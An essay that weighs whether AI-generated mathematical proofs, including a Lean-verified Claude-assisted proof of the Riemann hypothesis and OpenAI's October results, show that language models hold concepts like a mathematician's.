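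### From a proof to its author

In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used a search program to prove a fact about Pythagorean triples, such as 3, 4 and 5. If you colour every number from 1 to 7,825 red or blue, all three members of some triple will have the same colour. The program worked only with true-or-false variables, one for each number, and had no representation of triangles or even of squaring. So a system can produce a correct proof without having the relevant concepts.

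A language model's proof, unlike the search program's, is full of terms like "elliptic curve", but this says little about the model's internals. Let $H$ be the hypothesis that the model's internal representations resemble a mathematician's, and let $V$ be the observation that its proof uses standard mathematical terms. By Bayes' theorem,

$$\frac{P(H \mid V)}{P(\text{not } H \mid V)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(V \mid H)}{P(V \mid \text{not } H)}.$$

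Training on human mathematics makes standard terms very likely whether or not $H$ is true. If the two probabilities in the right-hand fraction are 0.99 and 0.95, even odds become only about 51 to 49. Writing in Lean makes human terms even more likely, because the proof has to connect with definitions that people have already put in Lean's library. By contrast, the small networks that learned to add by rotation had no human text to imitate, so the sines and cosines researchers found in them were informative.

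A finished proof also leaves out the failed attempts. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* points out that a model may propose thousands of flawed arguments, while Lean accepts only arguments that pass its checks. The rejected attempts might be better evidence of the model's concepts than the finished proof, since they would show whether it makes the kinds of mistakes mathematicians make.

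Some philosophers think formal proofs omit much of what a mathematician knows. *Epistemic Value of Proof* describes their argument that informal proofs contain knowledge of the subject, whereas formal proofs consist only of symbols and rules. If they are right, a proof written in Lean is particularly poor evidence of its author's concepts.

A new proof is still evidence against the simplest sceptical view, that a model only associates familiar strings. With two options at each of 1,000 steps, there are about $10^{301}$ possible routes, far too many to try blindly, so the model must favour steps that are likely to work. It could do this using general concepts, but it could also use a very large collection of narrow rules, with a proof checker to catch the mistakes.

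### Unit distances and the October release

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among $n$ points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Four points can have five such pairs, if they form two equilateral triangles that share a side. Erdős conjectured that the maximum number of pairs grows only slightly faster than $n$, and that for every $\epsilon > 0$ it stays below $n^{1+\epsilon}$ once $n is large enough. Refuting this requires arrangements with at least $n^{1+\delta}$ pairs, for some fixed $\delta > 0$ and arbitrarily large $n$.

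OpenAI announced in May 2026 that one of its models had refuted the conjecture. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, this was the first time a language model had resolved a somewhat famous problem. Other people reused the technique within a week. Their reuse is better evidence than the proof's vocabulary that the proof contains concepts people recognise, because a reader has to understand how a method works before applying it elsewhere. It is still weak evidence about the model's internals. Chess players have long borrowed ideas from chess engines without assuming that the engines represent the board as they do.

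On 6 October OpenAI released several hundred more results in 722 manuscripts, along with an announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Understanding AI counts 706 significant results. Both figures could be right, since a manuscript is not the same as a result. Many of the manuscripts came with Lean proofs, but OpenAI warned that the results without them could contain errors.

The release included a result about the zeta function, which for complex numbers $s$ with real part above 1 is

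$$\zeta(s) = 1 + \frac{1}{2^s} + \frac{1}{3^s} + \frac{1}{4^s} + \cdots$$

and which mathematicians extend to almost all other complex numbers. It is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The Riemann hypothesis states that every other zero has real part exactly $\frac{1}{2}$. OpenAI's model proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, the weaker statement that the real parts all stay below some fixed number less than 1.

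These zeros determine how evenly the primes are spread. One measure of this spread is the sum of $\log p$ over every power of a prime $p$ up to $X$. For $X = 10$, the prime powers are 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 8 and 9, so the sum is $3\log 2 + 2\log 3 + \log 5 + \log 7 \approx 7.83$. The sum is roughly $X$, and the Riemann hypothesis implies that it differs from $X$ by at most a constant times $\sqrt{X}(\log X)^2$.

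OpenAI's model produced a 199-page paper explaining its proof. According to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, researchers found many familiar ideas in it. The Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating said that people had toyed with many of them but perhaps lacked the courage, foresight or mental capacity to combine them. His description could apply equally to a system with a mathematician's concepts and a much larger memory and to one organised in some other way that had learned from the same papers.

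### Checking the Riemann proof

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, written in about 17 million lines of Lean. The next day the communities around Lean and its main library, Mathlib, certified the proof in a joint statement, which IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026) reprints in full.

The communities first had to confirm that Alpöge's theorem was the Riemann hypothesis. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had already reported a formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, so people had fixed its meaning before the machine proof existed. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement. Dozens of people compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof.

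Several checkers written in different programming languages then accepted that export. Two of them come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false proof, though those formal proofs rely on set theory. Some later newspaper articles treated the result as unconfirmed, but by the end of November nobody had documented a serious error. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, requires publication, general acceptance and a wait of at least two years before it considers an award.

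The certificate confirms that the proof's logic is valid but doesn't explain its ideas. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who helped verify the result, told Hindustan Times that "we just don't know what the proof is".

### Multiplicity without derivatives

Alpöge's four-page note, much of which thezvi quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, gives a partial answer. Alpöge says the argument descends from one Sergei Stepanov used in 1969 to prove a simpler analogue of the hypothesis. Stepanov showed that, for suitable polynomials $f$, the number of solutions to equations such as $y^2 = f(x)$ modulo a prime $q$ differs from $q$ by at most a constant times $\sqrt{q}$.

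The method depends on multiplicity. A polynomial has a zero of multiplicity $\ell$ at $a$ if $(x-a)^\ell$ divides it and no higher power does. If a non-zero polynomial of degree $D$ has $N$ different zeros, each of multiplicity at least $\ell$, then $N\ell \le D$. Stepanov's idea was to construct a polynomial of fairly low degree with a zero of high multiplicity at every $x$ for which $f(x)$ is a non-zero square. In a standard version of the argument, $D$ is at most about $\ell q/2 + C(\ell^2 + q)$ for some constant $C$. Dividing by $\ell$ gives

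$$N \le \frac{q}{2} + C\left(\ell + \frac{q}{\ell}\right).$$

Each such $x$ gives two solutions, one for each square root, so the total is at most about $q$. A similar argument for the values of $x$ where $f(x)$ is not a square gives a lower bound. The error is smallest when $\ell$ is close to $\sqrt{q}$. If $q$ is about 10,000, then $\ell + q/\ell$ is about 1,010 for $\ell = 10$, 200 for $\ell = 100$, and 1,010 again for $\ell = 1{,}000$.

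Mathematicians detect multiplicity by taking derivatives, but whole numbers have no derivatives in the ordinary sense. Alpöge used a chain of theta lifts instead. A theta lift turns one highly symmetrical function into another using a theta function, which is built from sums such as $\sum_n e^{-\pi n^2 t}$. He writes that he combined two ideas from a simplified problem, one of which was itself new, and steered the work to a setting where they might apply. Claude supplied many of the later steps, including the suggestion that a sum over prime powers up to $X$ needed a chain of about $\sqrt{X}$ lifts, each imitating multiplicity. Alpöge found this astonishing, but added that it could hardly have been anything else.

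His second thought makes sense because the best multiplicity in Stepanov's argument is about $\sqrt{q}$, so if the analogy holds, $\sqrt{X}$ is a natural length to try. Claude's suggestion looks like a mathematician's use of an analogy, in a setting where no published paper gave the answer. Benson-Tilsen thought that a model's fluent writing alone was no reason to expect this kind of step. But this is one example, which Alpöge chose from what he says were tens, and he doesn't say how many suggestions failed. Anthropic's researchers could test directly whether Claude used the analogy by checking whether a pattern in its activations that represents multiplicity in Stepanov's argument also influences the length it proposes for the chain.

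Alpöge also admits that his account has limits. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports a footnote in which he says that he is not yet expert in Claude's parts of the argument, and that his description of them, which draws on a machine-written summary, "might make zero sense". He also acknowledged limited mastery of higher-rank automorphic forms, according to IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026). These are among the symmetrical functions that the proof uses. Claude's summary could be accurate about the mathematics and still be wrong about how Claude found it, just as its account of adding 36 and 59 described a valid method that it hadn't used.

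Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has since explained the basic argument in 15 steps. According to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*, his account links the primes to elliptic curves, theta functions and complex multiplication, an extra symmetry that some elliptic curves have. All are established subjects. A central idea is to construct objects whose divisibility conflicts with a limit on their size. In the simplest case, a whole number that is divisible by $2^{10}$ and smaller than 1,000 in size must be 0, because any non-zero multiple of $2^{10}$ is at least 1,024 in size. Mathematicians have used such conflicts since the nineteenth century, for example to prove that $e$ is not a solution of any polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients.

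So at least the outline of the proof can be put into human concepts. Rubinstein wrote his account with help from Claude and two other AI systems, and Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that its 265-page second version still lacked readable proofs of several steps. By the end of November, the mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki had prepared a 1,155-page exposition, and a project called rh-lean-roadmap had published one of 1,687 pages. AI did much of the work on these as well, and no independent mathematician had reviewed either in full.

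### From 17 million lines to 76,000

The enormous length of the original proof might suggest an inhuman way of thinking. That impression comes partly from Alpöge's mention of a written version of more than 250,000 pages, a figure that newspapers repeated. On 23 November he said he had been joking, but the Lean code really was that long, and he agreed that it contained a lot of garbage.

Volunteers tried to shorten the proof's code by deleting everything that the final theorem didn't use. According to IT之家's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%*, they could remove only about 8%, and the trimmed version never compiled. They found that the final argument took up just 6.6% of the code. The rest built the tools for it, including many well-known theories that nobody had yet added to Mathlib, so much of the length came from gaps in the library.

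On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic released two rewritten versions of the proof. One has about 300,000 lines of code and extensive explanations for readers. The other has about 76,000 lines, not counting comments and blank lines. Techno-Science reports that Rubinstein finished checking the shorter version the next day and found no errors, and that Andrew Sutherland of MIT also obtained favourable results. Independent checks have therefore confirmed that the shorter code is valid, but when Sernau released it, no mathematician had read the whole proof and there was no accompanying paper.

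Sernau explained that, as part of the method, he and Claude replaced definitions with what they stood for until they had one long, flat proof, looked for simplifications, and then packed the result into definitions again. Suppose one file defines "even" and another defines "double", both meaning that a number equals $2k$ for some whole number $k$, and each file proves the same facts about its own term. Deleting unused code won't remove the duplication, because the proof uses both terms. Expanding the definitions makes the duplication obvious, and a single definition can then replace both. Some parts of the proof needed entirely new arguments instead.

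Duplication in Claude's files doesn't show that its internal representations are fractured, although it resembles what Kumar and colleagues found in their skull network, which stored one idea in several unconnected pieces. Claude also wrote all the code of the shorter versions, with people giving direction and advice, and by the same reasoning those would show that its concepts are unified. The sprawling library and the compact one more likely differ because people asked for different things. Human programmers who work quickly on separate files also define the same thing twice.

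### Would a useful new definition be better evidence?

A proof can be original even if it uses only existing concepts. In February 2026 the Fields medallist Martin Hairer said he had not seen a convincing example of a language model producing a genuinely new idea or concept. An essay on the security expert Bruce Schneier's website was still sceptical in August. The same month, Anthropic described a smaller result by Claude, on the zeros of the zeta function, as extending mathematicians' ideas.

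Hairer's complaint suggests testing whether a model introduces a new definition that mathematicians find useful. This test avoids the vocabulary problem, because a model can't copy a definition that isn't in its training text. A system with concepts very unlike ours might still produce valid definitions, but we would expect people to find few of them natural or helpful.

New names alone can't pass such a test, because most of the new names in any large Lean library merely shorten the code. The idea must also be absent from the literature, including under another name or in an isomorphic form. It must make problems easier beyond the one it was made for, and people must use it on them for that reason. The number of attempts matters too, because if a model proposes 10,000 definitions and mathematicians adopt one, their choice may be better evidence about their own concepts than about the model's.

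If mathematicians adopted a definition that a model introduced, that would be strong evidence that models can form concepts that people can share. The lack of such a definition would be much weaker evidence that they can't, since many excellent mathematicians never introduce one that others adopt.

The Riemann proof has not passed the test so far. At first glance, Keating thought it used "completely different ingredients" from OpenAI's October proof, and the Lean and Mathlib communities expect mathematicians to explain new ideas in it. But James Maynard, also at Oxford, told Hindustan Times it was too early to say how much of the proof was deep new theory and how much used existing techniques.

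Its method may already be useful elsewhere. On 29 November Axiom Math, a company that develops AI for mathematics, announced an extension to the zeta functions of certain other number systems. According to Root.cz, an independent check the next day confirmed that the code compiled and relied on exactly three declared assumptions. Someone still has to confirm that those assumptions match the published theorems they are meant to express. Even if they do, the extension would show only that the method is reusable, not that it contains a new concept.

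### What the forecasts got wrong

Terence Tao, another Fields medallist, said in March 2026 that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would probably require either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. About five weeks before Alpöge's announcement, he thought the problem needed something beyond current AI and mentioned 2050 as a possible date.

His predicted date was far too late, but he may have been right about the mathematics. Rubinstein's account suggests a new connection between the primes and a chain of constructions from elliptic curves and theta functions. If that description holds up, the proof undermines the view that models can only solve minor problems with standard methods. It also makes Hairer's doubt about new concepts weaker than it was in February, but does not refute it. Tao also predicted, as reported in Live Science's *AI is solving 'impossible'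 math problems*, that AI would soon work through thousands of conjectures and settle a few high-profile ones. The October release was a large step in that direction.

Mathematicians also disagree about how much credit a proof deserves before anyone understands it. Brian Conrad of Stanford called it outrageous that Alpöge had released an argument he did not fully understand. Frank Calegari of the University of Chicago defended him, borrowing the mathematician Daniel Litt's image of a library that contains every possible book. On this view, Alpöge took the right book off the shelf and did not claim to have written it in the traditional way. Calegari thinks the work of understanding can now begin.

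The library image fits the state of human understanding but is misleading about what Claude did, because finding one correct book among all possible books is as hard as writing it. Whatever guided Claude's choices had to distinguish promising steps from hopeless ones, and we can't tell how from the proof alone.

### Proofs that people cannot read

People also produce proofs that hardly anyone can follow, so a proof's difficulty does not by itself show that the concepts behind it are alien. The classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups, fills more than 10,000 pages by about a hundred mathematicians. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any map by having a computer check nearly 2,000 cases. Spektrum's *Beweisprüfer und KI* reports that when Peter Scholze wanted to be sure of one of his own proofs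 in 2020, he asked the Lean community for help because no one else knew the area well enough.

The length and difficulty of the Riemann proof are therefore poor evidence that Claude's concepts differ from a mathematician's. HeadTopics' *AIが数学界屈指の難問「リーマン予想」を証明。人間はその解読に苦闘している* quotes Abhishek Saha of Queen Mary University of London, who expected that mathematicians working together could reduce the proof to fewer than 10,000 readable pages, and possibly fewer than 1,000. That would make it shorter than the classification.

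The cases still differ in who understood what at the time of publication. Scholze understood his argument and wanted it checked. The experts on finite groups each understood their own part. Alpöge released a checked argument and then set out to understand it. Mathematicians can ask Claude to explain any step, and they can test its explanation by working through the mathematics or formalising it in Lean. But Lean can't check Claude's account of what led it to that step.
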